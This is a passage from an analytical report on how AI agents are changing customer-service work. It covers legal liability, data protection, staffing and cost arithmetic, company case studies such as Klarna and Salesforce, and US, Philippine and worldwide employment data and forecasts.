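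This kind of liability doesn't clearly favour using human representatives, since a company is generally liable for their wrong information too. But an AI agent can repeat an error on a larger scale. If it gave 1,000 passengers the same wrong answer and each lost C$650, the airline could owe C$650,000. Engineers can lower the error rate and keep records of what the software told each customer, but courts and lawmakers decide who pays for the errors that remain.

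Data-protection law limits the customer data that companies can use to create lessons for shared memory. Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company that collects personal data for one purpose can't freely use it for an incompatible one, and it shouldn't keep more than it needs. Customers can ask for deletion in many circumstances. The regulation also restricts decisions made entirely by software if they have legal or similarly serious effects, which could cover a rejected insurance claim but probably not a password reset.

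Pooling conversations across companies raises further legal questions. In February 2025, a federal judge in California refused to dismiss a lawsuit against Google over software it provides to other companies' contact centres. The callers argued that Google's ability to use their conversations for its own purposes, such as training AI, made it an eavesdropper under state law. The ruling did not decide whether Google had broken the law.

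The GDPR does not cover a lesson that identifies nobody, such as "check whether a gift card has expired", but it does cover the conversation behind the lesson, and software may have copied details from that conversation into summaries and search indexes. Lin and colleagues describe a system that makes every memory derived from a deleted passage unreadable. When the software had summarised whole conversations at a time, deleting 1% of the original messages erased 73% of the memories. When it had worked through four messages at a time, the same deletions erased 3.8%. Developers can therefore make deletion erase far fewer memories, provided that they plan for it before the memory fills up.

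### Customers who want a person

Better memory might not satisfy customers who object to AI itself. In a survey that the research firm Gartner published in July 2024, 64% of 5,728 customers said they would prefer companies not to use AI in customer service. Their most common concern was that it would become harder to reach a person. Part of this preference may therefore come from experience with poor chatbots and long phone menus. If so, better service would weaken it.

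An experiment can separate a dislike of AI from a dislike of bad service by keeping the service the same and changing only what customers know about it. Xueming Luo and colleagues did this in a 2019 *Marketing Science* study of sales calls to more than 6,200 customers of a financial company. When customers didn't know they were talking to a chatbot, it sold as much as skilled employees and four times as much as inexperienced ones. Purchases fell by almost 80% when customers learned at the start of the call that they were talking to a machine.

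The chatbot's words were otherwise the same, so its quality can't explain the fall. But customers didn't ask for these sales calls, and somebody who wants a refund at midnight may care much less who provides it. The experiment and the survey also predate today's AI agents. A more relevant experiment would separately vary whether customers know they are dealing with AI and whether it solves their problem. If disclosure made no difference among customers whose problems were solved, better quality would be enough to win them over.

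Companies can't lawfully get round the problem in the EU by hiding the AI, because the AI Act requires AI systems to make clear that they are not human unless that is obvious. Spain also passed a law in December 2025 that lets customers of large companies ask for a human representative. Where laws like Spain's apply, some contacts will go to people however good the software becomes.

### Where the gap could close, and how to tell

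The evidence for AI agents is strongest for contacts where the company has written down the rule, the agent can carry out the remedy, and a record shows whether it worked. Order tracking, simple cancellations and questions about a bonus scheme usually meet these conditions. Contacts that involve several systems should also meet them as companies connect those systems. Disputes with conflicting records, requests for exceptions and complaints without a single right answer are harder, because shared lessons don't give the agent the authority it lacks or a reliable way to measure success.

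A company could test whether the gap has closed by randomly assigning similar customer contacts to human representatives, an AI agent with a fixed memory, and an otherwise identical agent that keeps learning. A month later, it would check the accounts and follow up with a sample of customers from each group, including those who never came back. It would also count errors that affected other people, such as a refund sent to another customer's card. If the learning agent caught up with the representatives and the fixed one didn't, that would be direct evidence for the systems-engineering argument.

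The trial should run through at least one policy change. *Context2Agent Bench* (2026) is a useful model because it has separate test cases for new, changed and unchanged rules, which show whether an update has caused damage elsewhere. *PolicyBank* (2026) follows some tasks immediately with a variation on the same problem, to test whether an AI agent can apply what it has just learned.

A company could fairly quickly compare its AI agent with its representatives on common contacts. If both resolve about 80% of their contacts, a trial with 10,000 contacts in each group can measure the difference to within about one percentage point. With 300 disputed bills in each group, the margin of error is more than six points, so the company could need many months to learn whether the agent handles them as well as its staff do.

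## How automated contacts turn into fewer staff

Employers can cut staff without running such a trial, and many look instead at the share of contacts the AI agent now handles. That share is a poor guide to how many representatives they still need, because AI usually takes over the shortest contacts first.

### Half the contacts, a third of the staff

Suppose a company receives 10 million contacts a year, and each takes a representative six minutes on average. That is one million hours of work. A full-time job has about 2,000 paid hours a year, but holidays, training, breaks and waiting for the next contact may leave only 1,250 for handling contacts. The company therefore needs 1,000,000 / 1,250 = 800 representatives.

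An AI agent then takes over the easier half of the contacts, which used to take four minutes each. Since the average across all contacts was six minutes, the other half must average eight. Those 5 million contacts still need 667,000 hours, or 533 people, so automating half of its contacts lets the company cut a third of its staff.

Some of the customers the AI agent handles will also come back to a representative with the same problem. If a tenth do, and each takes eight minutes, the company needs another 53 people.

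| | Contacts handled by people | Minutes each | Hours | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 10 million | 6 | 1,000,000 | 800 |
| AI takes the easier half | 5 million | 8 | 667,000 | 533 |
| A tenth of AI's contacts return | 5.5 million | 8 | 733,000 | 587 |

In general, the share of staff that the company can do without is

a × (m − r × h) / t

Here a is the share of contacts that AI takes over, m is the average number of minutes those contacts used to take, r is the share of them that return to a person, h is the average number of minutes each returned contact then takes, and t is the old average for all contacts. In the example, this gives 0.5 × (4 − 0.1 × 8) / 6 ≈ 27%. If half of the contacts AI took over returned to a person, the saving would be zero, even if containment looked good.

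An AI assistant that saved 12% of the remaining hours, roughly what Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated for the one they studied, would reduce the 587 posts to about 517, while a rise in contacts would add posts. Small companies may save less than the formula predicts. A company with eight representatives may still need all eight after AI has taken half the calls, because it needs at least two on the phones from early morning until late evening.

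### What the employer saves and pays

If payroll taxes and benefits add 30% to the median American representative's pay of $44,770, the employer pays about $58,200 a year. If replacing and training each representative who leaves costs $15,000, the middle of the industry estimates that Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite, an employer that loses 40% of its representatives a year spends another $6,000 per post. The total of $64,200 is about $51 per productive hour, so a four-minute contact costs $3.42 and an eight-minute one $6.85.

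*Intercom monetizes AI per resolution*, by the investment research firm Sacra, gives a much higher figure of roughly $10 to $15 for each problem a person resolves. At $51 an hour, that would pay for 12 to 18 minutes of work, which may be realistic for software support but not for order tracking.

List prices for AI agents are lower. Fin, an AI agent that works with most companies' existing service software, costs $0.99 per "outcome". Salesforce's *Agentforce Pricing* lists $2 per conversation, or $2 per problem solved by its ready-made Help Agent. Customers can instead buy credits and pay for each action the software takes. In Salesforce's examples, telling a customer where an order is costs $0.20, and changing a reservation by phone costs $0.60. Salesforce completed its purchase of Fin, the company formerly called Intercom, in September (Salesforce, 2026).

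The definition of an outcome affects the real price. Fin charges for a resolution when the customer asks for no further help after its last answer, so the employer could pay for a customer who gave up. It also charges $0.99 when it completes a procedure that the employer has set up to end with a representative, whom the employer must also pay. Constellation Research's *Salesforce takes a run at outcome-based Help Agent pricing* predicts haggling over such definitions. These definitions also matter for sales claims, such as Salesforce's statement that Fin resolves 76% of queries on average.

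The employer also has to connect the AI agent to its own systems. CX Today's *Salesforce Introduces Prebuilt Service Agent With Outcome-Based Pricing Model* reports that Salesforce concedes building a service agent on its platform "was real work", because each company had to connect its documents, define the actions and set up every channel. MagicFuse's *Agentforce Cost in 2026*, a weak source because it is a company blog, estimates that this kind of work often costs at least as much as the first year's licences. Clark's *Will AI Cost More Than Offshore Human Agents in Customer Service?* also includes the cost of document search, controls and the software that coordinates them.

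The table below applies these prices to the company that went from 800 representatives to 587. It assumes 20 specialists, at $100,000 each, update the documents and check the AI agent's conversations. It also assumes the AI agent makes one more mistake per 100 contacts than representatives do, and that each mistake costs $40 to fix. In the last column, the company starts with outsourced staff abroad, at an assumed $20,000 a year per post.

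| $ million a year | US staff, AI at $0.99 | US staff, AI at $2 | Offshore staff, AI at $0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved on 213 posts | 13.7 | 13.7 | 4.3 |
| AI charges for 5 million contacts | −5.0 | −10.0 | −5.0 |
| Specialists | −2.0 | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| Extra errors | −2.0 | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| Result | 4.7 | −0.3 | −4.7 |

The result depends at least as much on whom the AI replaces as on how well it works. At the lower price, the company saves $4.7 million a year if the AI replaces American staff and loses about as much if it replaces offshore staff. Integration could use up all of the first year's saving. A buyer this large would probably negotiate a discount, and simple contacts cost far less when the company pays by the action. At $0.20 per contact, the AI charges would fall to $1 million and the offshore loss to $0.7 million.

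Prices could also rise. Gartner (2026) forecast in January that AI will cost more than $3 per resolution by 2030, which is more than many offshore representatives cost. It expects data centres to become more expensive, AI companies to stop selling below cost, and AI to need more computing as it takes on harder requests. At $3, the AI charges in the example would be $15 million, and even the American contact centre would lose money. However, Gartner's forecast partly assumes that AI will be doing harder work, which should be compared with the $6.85 that an eight-minute contact costs with an American representative. At $3, AI would still be cheaper for those contacts if it resolved them.

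Gartner sells research and advice to customer service managers and to the technology companies that supply them. Its surveys suggest that few managers have found the savings they hoped for. In *AI ROI falls short for customer service*, Gibson (2026) reports that only 4% of the 275 service leaders Gartner surveyed in July and August 2026 had achieved the return they expected from AI. That result depends on what the leaders expected as well as on how the software performed.

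Disappointing returns don't necessarily protect jobs. In March, Gartner (2026) predicted that more than half of customer service organisations will double their technology spending by 2028 without an equivalent cut in staff. Gartner analyst Emily Potosky said that employers were cutting representatives "to fund AI" rather than because AI was ready to take over. If she is right, some representatives are losing their jobs before AI can do them, which doesn't follow from the systems-engineering argument.

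### Shrinking without layoffs

The company in the example can cut its 213 posts without dismissing anybody. If 40% of its representatives leave each year and it hires no replacements, it will have 587 left after about nine months. With turnover of 20%, the same reduction will take about a year and a half.

Hardly any of this appears in layoff figures. Most representatives who quit would have quit anyway, and official statistics record them as quits. But the company advertises fewer jobs than it otherwise would. Applicants who would have got those jobs lose out, and they have no way of knowing it.

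An employer can also transfer a representative to another department, such as sales. The representative stays employed and the company's total headcount stays the same, but customer service has one fewer job and sales may have one fewer vacancy.

Outsourcing hides the loss in a different way. A company that buys its customer service from a supplier can send that supplier fewer contacts or renew a smaller contract without changing its own headcount. The supplier may then move its staff to another client or lay them off, and any layoffs will appear under the supplier's name, often in another country. A company's own layoff figures show the losses clearly only when it dismisses its own representatives.

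Managers report using hiring freezes, transfers and attrition more than forced reductions. In Gartner's summer survey, 45% of leaders reported a hiring freeze, 39% were moving representatives to other parts of the business, and 20% reported forced reductions, according to *AI’s effect on customer service headcount* (Gibson, 2026). In an earlier Gartner survey in autumn 2025, 63% were reducing frontline staff gradually as people left.

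### Klarna

In February 2024, the Swedish payments company Klarna announced that an AI agent built with OpenAI had held 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of Klarna's customer service chats. Klarna said the agent did the work of 700 full-time representatives, satisfied customers as well as human representatives did, and would add about $40 million to that year's profit. It also said customers now finished in under two minutes, down from 11.

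These figures are hard to reconcile unless most of the chats involved very little human work. If each of the 2.3 million chats had occupied a representative for 11 minutes, handling them would have taken about 4,000 people, each working 1,250 productive hours a year. Seven hundred people could spend only about 1.9 minutes on each chat. The 11 minutes may have included waiting, representatives may have handled several chats at once, and some customers might never have contacted a person about a small problem. The claim of 700 is therefore a better guide to the effect on staff than the claim of two-thirds.

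Klarna bought most of its customer service from outside suppliers, so the 700 were not employees it dismissed. In May 2025, its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given too much weight to cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting people to work from home on flexible hours, starting with a small pilot, so that customers could always reach a person. IBTimes UK's *Firms That Replaced Human Workers With AI Are Now Having to Rehire* (2026) treats Klarna as a leading example of an "AI boomerang". But the return to people was only partial, because Klarna kept using its AI agent for most enquiries.

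### Salesforce

Marc Benioff, chief executive of Salesforce, said in August 2025 that the company had reduced its support staff from about 9,000 to about 5,000, CX Dive reports. He attributed the reduction to AI agents. The 44% cut is the largest of these four cases.

Press reports often describe Salesforce's reduction of 4,000 support jobs as layoffs. Salesforce said that September that its AI agents had reduced the number of support cases, that it no longer needed to replace support engineers who left, and that it had moved hundreds of employees into sales and other departments. It did not say how many of the 4,000 left the company and how many moved to other departments.

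Salesforce has since said that its AI agent handled 4.3 million enquiries on its help site and resolved 70% of them. A 70% resolution rate alongside a 44% cut would fit the staffing example, in which the remaining contacts take longer, though the two figures come from different dates. Salesforce sells the software it credits for the cut and uses its own help site to advertise it, which is a reason to be careful about its explanation for the cut, even if the cut is real.

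### Uber

On 22 July 2026, Uber cut 10% of the jobs in its community operations team, which handles customer support. The Star's *Uber cuts 10% of customer service jobs to ‘embrace’ AI* (2026), a Bloomberg report, says this was the first time Uber had linked layoffs to AI. Uber doesn't publish the size of the team, so the number of jobs cut is unknown. Remote employees in the team also had to move to an office, which may lead more of them to leave.

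By its own account, Uber was reorganising so that it could use more AI later. It did not say that AI had already taken over the work. Its spokesperson listed simpler operations and more in-person work before the wish to "continue to embrace AI". Megha Yethadka, who runs the division, told staff it had become too complex and wrote: "We cannot scale frontier technology on top of fragmented processes."

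Six weeks later, Uber announced that it would cut 10% of its whole workforce, which was about 36,600 people at the end of June. It again spoke of simpler teams and fewer layers of management, but Axios' *Uber to cut 10% of workforce* (2026) notes that it didn't cite AI this time. The two cuts were the same proportion and Uber gave largely the same reasons for both, which suggests that it might have made the July cut without AI too.

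### Commonwealth Bank of Australia

In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank said it would cut 45 call-centre jobs because a new voice bot had reduced calls by about 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union disputed this, saying calls were rising and the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. In August, the bank apologised, admitted that the jobs were not redundant, and let the representatives stay.

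The bank kept automating after this reversal, which commentators often use as proof that AI can't replace representatives. In May 2026, it said that its chat platform was resolving almost nine in ten conversations without a representative. *AI Is No Longer Just Assisting Agents* (Carey, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg report that the bank has also cut hundreds of contractors, who worked for the outsourcing company Nutun, from a chat-support operation in Johannesburg. Over the previous six months, the bank had added more than 140 jobs in its Australian contact centres.

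A count of only the bank's Australian representatives would therefore show a gain, even though the total across both countries fell. The 45 Australians had a union that could publicly challenge the bank's figures. It is unclear whether the contractors had anything similar, and the job losses in Johannesburg were several times as large.

Other employers give less detail. Microsoft's support workforce, including contractors, has reportedly fallen from about 50,000 to 40,000 in recent years, according to Carey. Sky, the British broadcaster, cut 2,000 contact-centre jobs in 2025 in a restructuring that CXM's *Most Service Leaders Are Expanding Agent Responsibilities, Not Cutting Jobs, Gartner Finds* calls "AI-led". Hyatt, the hotel company, cut 30% of its own support staff in the Americas that year. It said the cuts had nothing to do with AI, but the head of its AI work told reporters that lower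 support costs were "clearly a driver" of automation. Companies can gain from either explanation, because crediting AI may impress investors and denying its role may avoid bad publicity.

### How common the cuts are

Surveys are a better guide to the typical employer than famous cases are. Gartner surveyed 321 service leaders in September and October 2025 and published results from that autumn in several releases, including those of December (Gartner, 2025) and April (Gartner, 2026). It surveyed 275 leaders in summer 2026 and published the results in November.

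| | Autumn 2025 (321 leaders) | Summer 2026 (275 leaders) |
|---|---|---|
| Had cut representatives because of AI | 20% | 21% |
| Average cut among those | not reported | 16.7% over 18 months |
| Layoffs | 31% had made or planned them, to March 2027 | 20% used forced reductions |
| Moving representatives to new roles within service | 75% | 71% |
| Had rehired after earlier cuts | not reported | 7% |
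| Planned to rehire within 18 months | not reported | 11% |

The share of employers that had cut staff because of AI barely changed in those nine or ten months, though the samples are so small that the true change could be several points either way. The two figures for layoffs aren't comparable, because the 31% includes planned layoffs, so they don't show that layoffs became less common. In the autumn survey, 55% of leaders also said that staffing was stable while they served more customers. Some of those organisations would presumably have hired more people without AI, and a survey about cuts doesn't measure that missed hiring.

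If every organisation in the summer survey were the same size, the cuts would amount to 0.21 × 16.7%, or about 3.5% of all representatives in 18 months. The real figure could be much higher if large employers cut more, or lower if managers blamed AI for cuts they would have made anyway. More than twice as many leaders reported a hiring freeze as reported cutting staff because of AI. At 40% annual turnover, a complete freeze would shrink a team by a third in a year, so many of the freezes must be partial or recent, or have other causes.

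Executives whose companies sell to contact centres make different forecasts. Ashish Nagar, chief executive of Level AI, which sells AI for customer service, told Carey that he expects customer service employment to fall by 10% to 30% over the next five to ten years. Tony Bates runs Genesys, which sells the systems through which both representatives and AI agents serve customers. He argues for "redistribution" instead of replacement, with representatives spending more time on exceptions and upset customers (Bates (2026), in *Genesys CEO*). Each forecast fits what the executive's company sells, but the two conflict less than they seem to, because representatives could do more interesting work while their number fell by a fifth.

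### What rehiring means

Gartner (2026) predicted in February that half of the companies that cut customer service staff because of AI will rehire by 2027, under different job titles. Gartner analyst Kathy Ross said in November that the new survey supported this. In the survey, 21% of organisations had cut staff because of AI, while 7% had rehired and another 11% planned to. But the rehiring figures covered "previous reductions" without limiting them to AI, so they may include employers that cut staff in a slow year and hired when business recovered. Some of the 11% may also not rehire as planned.

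In a separate October forecast for all occupations, Gartner (2026) predicted that by 2029 employers will have rehired 30% of the workers they dismissed and replaced with AI, often at a higher cost, unless they plan their workforces better. The February forecast counted companies instead of workers. Under that measure, if the company in the staffing example cut 213 posts and then hired 30 people back because customers were waiting too long, it would count as having rehired, even though 183 of the posts were still gone.

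## What has happened to customer-service employment

Counts of the whole occupation can show whether there are fewer representatives overall, but company announcements and surveys of managers can't, because a job that disappears at one employer may reappear at its supplier or in another country. The counts seem to conflict. The number of representatives is falling in the United States and, on one estimate, worldwide, while the Philippine outsourcing industry reports continued growth.

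### Two years of losses in the United States

The most detailed official count comes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which surveys employers about the occupations of their full-time and part-time staff. The survey, which excludes the self-employed, put the number of customer service representatives at 2,595,750 in May 2025. That was 130,180 (4.8%) fewer than a year earlier, while total employment grew by 0.8%, according to the Daily Herald's *US is starting to see heavy job losses in roles exposed to AI*. The fall was similar the year before. Contact Center Pipeline (2026), a trade magazine, gives the bureau's 2023 figure as 2,859,000, so the occupation shrank by about 9% in two years.

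Each estimate combines six rounds of the survey, spread over three years, and four of the six rounds behind the May 2025 figure were also used for the May 2024 figure. A sudden fall in employment therefore shows up only gradually. If employers were cutting faster by early 2025, the published loss is probably too small. The May 2025 figure also predates most of the recent progress in AI agents.

Customer-service representatives lost more jobs than workers in any other of the 18 occupations that the bureau considers likely to be affected by AI. The whole group, about 10 million workers, shrank by only 0.2%, but that includes medical secretaries, whose numbers are growing quickly with the healthcare industry. Without them, the group shrank by 1.6%, or very roughly 145,000 jobs, and representatives account for most of that loss. Some smaller occupations have shrunk faster. The number of credit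 authorisers, checkers and clerks has fallen by 26.2% since May 2022.

Other ways of counting give different totals. Data USA, which uses a household survey, reports 3.01 million representatives in 2024, up from 2.45 million in 2014. In household surveys people describe their own jobs, while in employer surveys companies sort their staff into official categories. Comparing a figure from one survey with a figure from the other could therefore show a rise or fall that never happened.

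### Fewer young representatives

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's dashboard, last updated on 21 October 2026, uses payroll records from ADP, the largest US payroll company. It shows that since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, the number of customer-service representatives has fallen noticeably among those aged 22 to 25 and those aged 26 to 30, but has grown in every older group.

When the dashboard began, its sample covered 25,000 firms that had used ADP for five years. In November 2022, these firms had 4.6 million workers whose occupations the researchers could identify. The sample leaves out firms that opened, closed or changed payroll company during those five years, and it doesn't represent the whole US labour market. The number of older representatives could therefore grow at these firms while the total number of representatives nationally falls.

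A hiring freeze could produce the age pattern even if AI were no better at young people's work than at older people's. Suppose a company has 100 representatives aged 30 or under and 100 who are older. In one year, 40 of the younger ones quit and 10 turn 31, while 10 of the older ones quit or retire. If the company hires nobody, it ends the year with 50 younger representatives and 100 older ones. The whole loss falls on the younger group, although the company has dismissed no one and may have no view about whose work AI does best.

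The field experiments with AI assistants would, if anything, suggest the opposite pattern, because assistants helped newcomers most, which should make inexperienced staff better value. Separate hiring and departure figures for each age would show whether employers are now avoiding young recruits or just recruiting less.

### A smaller world total

The broadest count comes from Revelio Labs, a data company that estimates workforces largely from online professional profiles. In *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026, it estimates that the number of call-centre workers worldwide has fallen 5.3% since its peak in December 2023. Revelio compared each quarter since 2009 with the same quarter a year earlier. Only the latest eight of the 70 comparisons show a fall, and the most recent fall is the steepest.

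The decline began in high-income countries. In middle-income countries, call-centre employment used to rise and fall with other office and administrative employment. After ChatGPT appeared, call-centre employment there stalled or fell while the rest of white-collar employment kept growing.

Profiles measure employment less directly than payrolls do. Some representatives don't have one, and others are slow to update theirs, so the latest figures are the least certain. If Cavell's estimate of 15.3 million contact-centre staff is about right, a fall of 5.3% amounts to more than 800,000 people. Cavell expects the number to grow until 2029, which would require the decline Revelio measures to reverse.

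Revelio also followed people who left call centres for other jobs. Only 10.8% of them moved into technical support, customer success (helping business customers get value from a product), or software and data work, where median pay was 7% to 13% higher. Half moved to other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay. These shares exclude anyone who didn't find another job. Better-paid office work is still expanding in middle-income countries, but a growing economy may not help former representatives much, because few people move from call centres into that work.

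### Growth in the Philippines

*The AI boom hasn't stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports the best-known evidence on the other side. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, points out that call-centre employment in the Philippines rose every year from 2016 to 2025 and nearly doubled, to 2 million. He believes AI has made call-centre work cheaper, so companies are buying more of it.

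The 2 million appears to be the total for the whole outsourcing industry, which also includes software, accounting and other office work. The country's contact-centre association reports 1.68 million workers for 2025, up 4% from 1.62 million, according to Newsbytes.PH's *PH contact center sector grows to 1.68 million workers despite AI expansion* (2026). That figure also includes workers in other business processes. SunStar's *IT-BPM eyes $42B exports, near 2 million jobs in 2026* reports that the wider industry body says demand is moving away from traditional contact-centre work towards analytics and project management. The total could therefore keep growing even after the number of people answering customers starts to fall.

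Official statistics are much lower. The Philippine Statistics Authority counted 849,058 workers in the industry in 2021, of whom 465,248 worked in customer relationship management. The industry body reported 8.4% growth to 1.57 million in 2022 (Desiderio, 2023, *IT-BPM beats 2022 revenue, jobs targets*), which implies about 1.45 million in 2021. The official survey showed growth of only 0.7% in 2022 (The Manila Times, 2025). The two sources evidently don't cover the same companies. The official figures are also too old to show any effect of ChatGPT, which appeared at the end of 2022.

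For India, Slok cites only the national unemployment rate, which fell from about 7% in 2021 to 6% in July 2026. This is weak evidence about outsourcing because the comparison starts during the pandemic. The rate also covers all workers, so call centres could lose many jobs without visibly changing it.

The Philippine industry has also become less confident. In July 2026 its main association, IBPAP (2026), forecast between 1.85 million and 2.14 million workers by 2028. Its earlier target was 2.5 million, and the bottom of the new range is below the 2025 level. A month before, the contact-centre association had said that its part of the industry alone was on track for 2.3 million workers. Nearshore Americas' *The Philippine Paradox* puts employment growth across the whole industry at 8.2% in 2023 and gives a forecast of 3.6% for 2026.

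These totals may miss some losses because they could still include suspended workers as employees. Philippine employers can place workers on "floating status", which suspends them for up to six months without formally dismissing them. Nearshore Americas reports that former employees of the outsourcing company TTEC allege it did this to at least 1,500 call-centre workers.

### How both can be true

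| Source | People covered | Method | Latest period | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bureau of Labor Statistics | US employees in the occupation | Employer survey | May 2025 | −4.8% in a year |
| Stanford Digital Economy Lab | Representatives at long-standing ADP clients in the US | Payroll records | October 2026 update | Down to age 30, up above it |
| Revelio Labs | Call-centre workers worldwide | Estimates from workforce data | About mid-2026 | −5.3% since December 2023 |
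| Newsbytes.PH | Philippine contact-centre and business-process workers | Industry association's figures | 2025 | +4% in a year |

The Philippine and American figures could both be right, since they describe different people. A country can also gain jobs while the world loses them. The Philippine association reported about 60,000 new jobs in 2025, while the worldwide total has fallen by more than 800,000 since its peak. Some of the new jobs may have moved from the United States. If a company dismisses 100 representatives in Ohio and its supplier hires 100 in Manila, the American count falls, the Philippine count rises and the world total stays the same.

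### Rival explanations for the decline

Offshoring alone doesn't seem to explain the decline in American jobs. The Philippines, the largest destination, added fewer than half as many jobs in 2025 as the United States lost in the year to May, though other countries may have taken some of the rest. The worldwide decline in Revelio's data is stronger evidence, because moving jobs between countries wouldn't cause it on its own.

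The effects of offshoring and AI are also hard to separate. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Fortune (2026) that people can trade labour across countries more easily "when language can be traded more seamlessly". An early translation tool on eBay raised international exports by 17.5%. If software translates a conversation or helps a representative in Manila reply in better English, an American may lose a job to someone abroad because AI made that person easier to hire.

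Another possible explanation is that companies hired too many representatives during the pandemic, when more people shopped and banked from home, and have been returning to normal. If so, hiring should return to about its old level. But US job advertisements for customer service are now roughly 10% below their pre-pandemic level, while advertisements for all jobs remain above it, according to Forrester's *How AI Impacts The Customer Service Job Market*. This counts against the explanation but doesn't rule it out, because a period of low hiring could follow a period of excess.

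Higher interest rates also discourage hiring, and the US central bank raised them sharply in 2022 and 2023. But they affect most employers, and total US employment kept growing while the number of representatives fell. Interest rates could explain the difference only if they hurt customer service much more than other work. That might have happened if the industries that employ many representatives, such as retail and insurance, suffered more than most. Comparing representatives with other staff at the same companies would test this.

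Older self-service technology is harder to rule out as a cause. The Bureau of Labor Statistics attributes its projected decline partly to mobile apps and self-service systems, which let customers do simple things without a representative. But such systems existed long before ChatGPT, and Revelio's world total kept growing in years when companies were introducing them. They probably slowed that growth. They could explain the recent fall without AI only if they had become much more effective at about the time language models arrived.

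Forrester reports that pay growth in customer service has stagnated since May 2025. This fits a decline caused by weaker demand for representatives better than one caused by fewer people wanting the jobs, because employers short of applicants would normally have to offer higher pay.

AI also doesn't fully explain the timing of the losses. About half of the two-year American loss came before May 2024, when few companies had AI agents that could do much more than answer simple questions. Across AI-exposed occupations in general, the Stanford researchers find that declines become statistically significant only in 2024 when they use their fullest set of controls, and they attribute earlier declines mostly to other causes.

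No public data set can show how much each cause contributed. Company records could, if they tracked customer contacts as well as staff and included the staff of outside suppliers.

| Explanation | What the records would show |
|---|---|
| AI agents | Staff falls soonest at companies that adopted AI agents soonest, as the software takes over contacts |
| Offshoring | People still handle the contacts, but more of those people work abroad |
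| End of the pandemic surge | The number of contacts itself returns to its 2019 level |
| Interest rates | Sales and other kinds of employment fall too, and recover when rates do |
| Older self-service | Staff also falls at companies without AI agents, as customers use apps and websites |

Researchers could then compare similar companies that adopted AI agents at different times, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared representatives who got their assistant at different times. They would need to count suppliers' staff too, because otherwise a company that moved its customer contacts to a supplier in Manila in the same month it bought an AI agent would appear to have automated those jobs.

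### Forecasts for 2030 and 2035

The official projection, which assumes gradual change, is that employment will fall by about 5% between 2025 and 2035. The bureau still expects 289,500 openings a year, all to replace people who leave the occupation.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2026) explains how the bureau reaches such figures. The bureau extends historical relationships into the future, assumes that technology will advance about as fast as before, and adjusts for AI only where it finds convincing evidence of lasting change. It also assumes full employment in the final year. It states that the projections are "not intended to be a forecast" and that its methods would probably fail if technology advanced much faster than in the past. The bureau does not automatically project job losses for occupations exposed to AI. TechInformed reports that it puts web developers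 in the same top exposure group as customer-service representatives but projects growth of nearly 4% for web developers.

The bureau's previous projection already looks too high. According to WageDex's *Career Outlook*, the bureau started from 2,814,000 jobs in 2024, a figure that covers more kinds of worker than the employer survey, and projected a 5.5% fall by 2034. That would leave about 2,659,000 jobs, only 7,000 fewer than the 2,666,000 in 2025 from which the new projection starts. Revisions to the data may account for part of the difference, but on these figures the occupation lost almost as many jobs in one year as the bureau had expected it to lose in ten.

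In *AI Will Reshape Customer Service Jobs In Dramatic Ways*, the research firm Forrester predicts a far larger fall, with AI eliminating 49% of current customer service jobs by 2030. The figure comes from a model based on assumptions about containment and how many staff a contact centre needs. Nicastro's *AI Will Eliminate Nearly Half of All Customer Service Jobs by 2030* gives the details for a large centre. In Forrester's model, its workforce falls from 1,191 to 880 after two years and 504 after five, when containment reaches 80%. The number of representatives falls from 1,000 to 200, while about 215 people work in new roles, such as building AI agents and advising on specialist subjects. Forrester expects smaller cuts at centres that serve other businesses, where it assumes 70% containment.

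The model removes 80% of the representatives when AI contains 80% of the contacts. This is right only if every contact takes the same amount of work. Suppose instead that the contacts AI takes over used to take five minutes each and the rest take ten, for an average of six. If a tenth of AI's contacts come back to a person and take ten minutes each, the formula from the staffing example gives a saving of 0.8 × (5 − 0.1 × 10) / 6 ≈ 53%. The centre would need about 467 representatives instead of 200, and its total staff would fall by 35% instead of 58%.

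Forrester warns that many contact centres won't reach the automation rates it projects, because they lack the necessary documents or connections, or because the consequences of mistakes would be too serious. It also expects far less disruption in the wider economy, where *AI-Led Job Disruption Will Escalate* forecasts that AI and automation will eliminate 6% of US jobs by 2030.

The table applies each forecast to the May 2025 count, with a continuation of the latest official rate of decline for comparison.

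| From May 2025 to May 2030 | Average fall per year | US representatives in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Official projection | 0.5% | 2.53 million |
| Latest annual decline continues | 4.8% | 2.03 million |
| Forrester's 49% | 12.6% | 1.32 million |

The recent rate of decline in employment would have to fall almost to zero to match the official projection, or more than double to match Forrester's. Because Forrester made its forecast in 2026, employment would have to fall even faster to reach the predicted level on time. Staff turnover would allow cuts that fast, but it is much less certain that AI agents can take over the work so quickly.

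### How much of the loss AI could explain

If the number of customer-service representatives had grown by 0.8% in the year to May 2025, as total employment did, there would have been about 152,000 more of them than the bureau found. That is roughly the most AI could have contributed to the shortfall that year, since the gap also includes the effects of offshoring, older self-service and anything else specific to the occupation. The maximum would be higher if customer-service employment would otherwise have grown faster than total employment.

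Employers' own accounts suggest a smaller number. In the survey Gibson reported, managers blamed AI for cuts that come to roughly 2.3% of representatives a year, or about 63,000 American jobs. But the survey covers a later period and leaves out posts that employers never filled. AI could plausibly account for anything from well under half of the gap to most of it. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* that Goldman Sachs also lists customer service among the fields where AI's effect is visible, though it describes the effects so far as "limited to a narrow set of industries and workers".

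The net loss of customer-service jobs is well established for the United States and likely for the world, but it is far from the disappearance that Altman described in July 2025. In May 2025, American employers still had about 91% as many representatives as in 2023.

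## Whether other office work is following

The sixth step of the systems-engineering argument is that other office work will follow customer service because it has the same structure. A customer contact is easier to automate when the company has written down the rule, has records of many past cases, can check the outcome, and receives the same kind of request thousands of times. Other occupations have these features to very different degrees.

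### Bookkeepers, programmers, lawyers and managers

| | Written procedures | Records of past cases | Checking the outcome | Similar cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service | For most routine contacts | Nearly complete | Within days, if the customer comes back | Very many |
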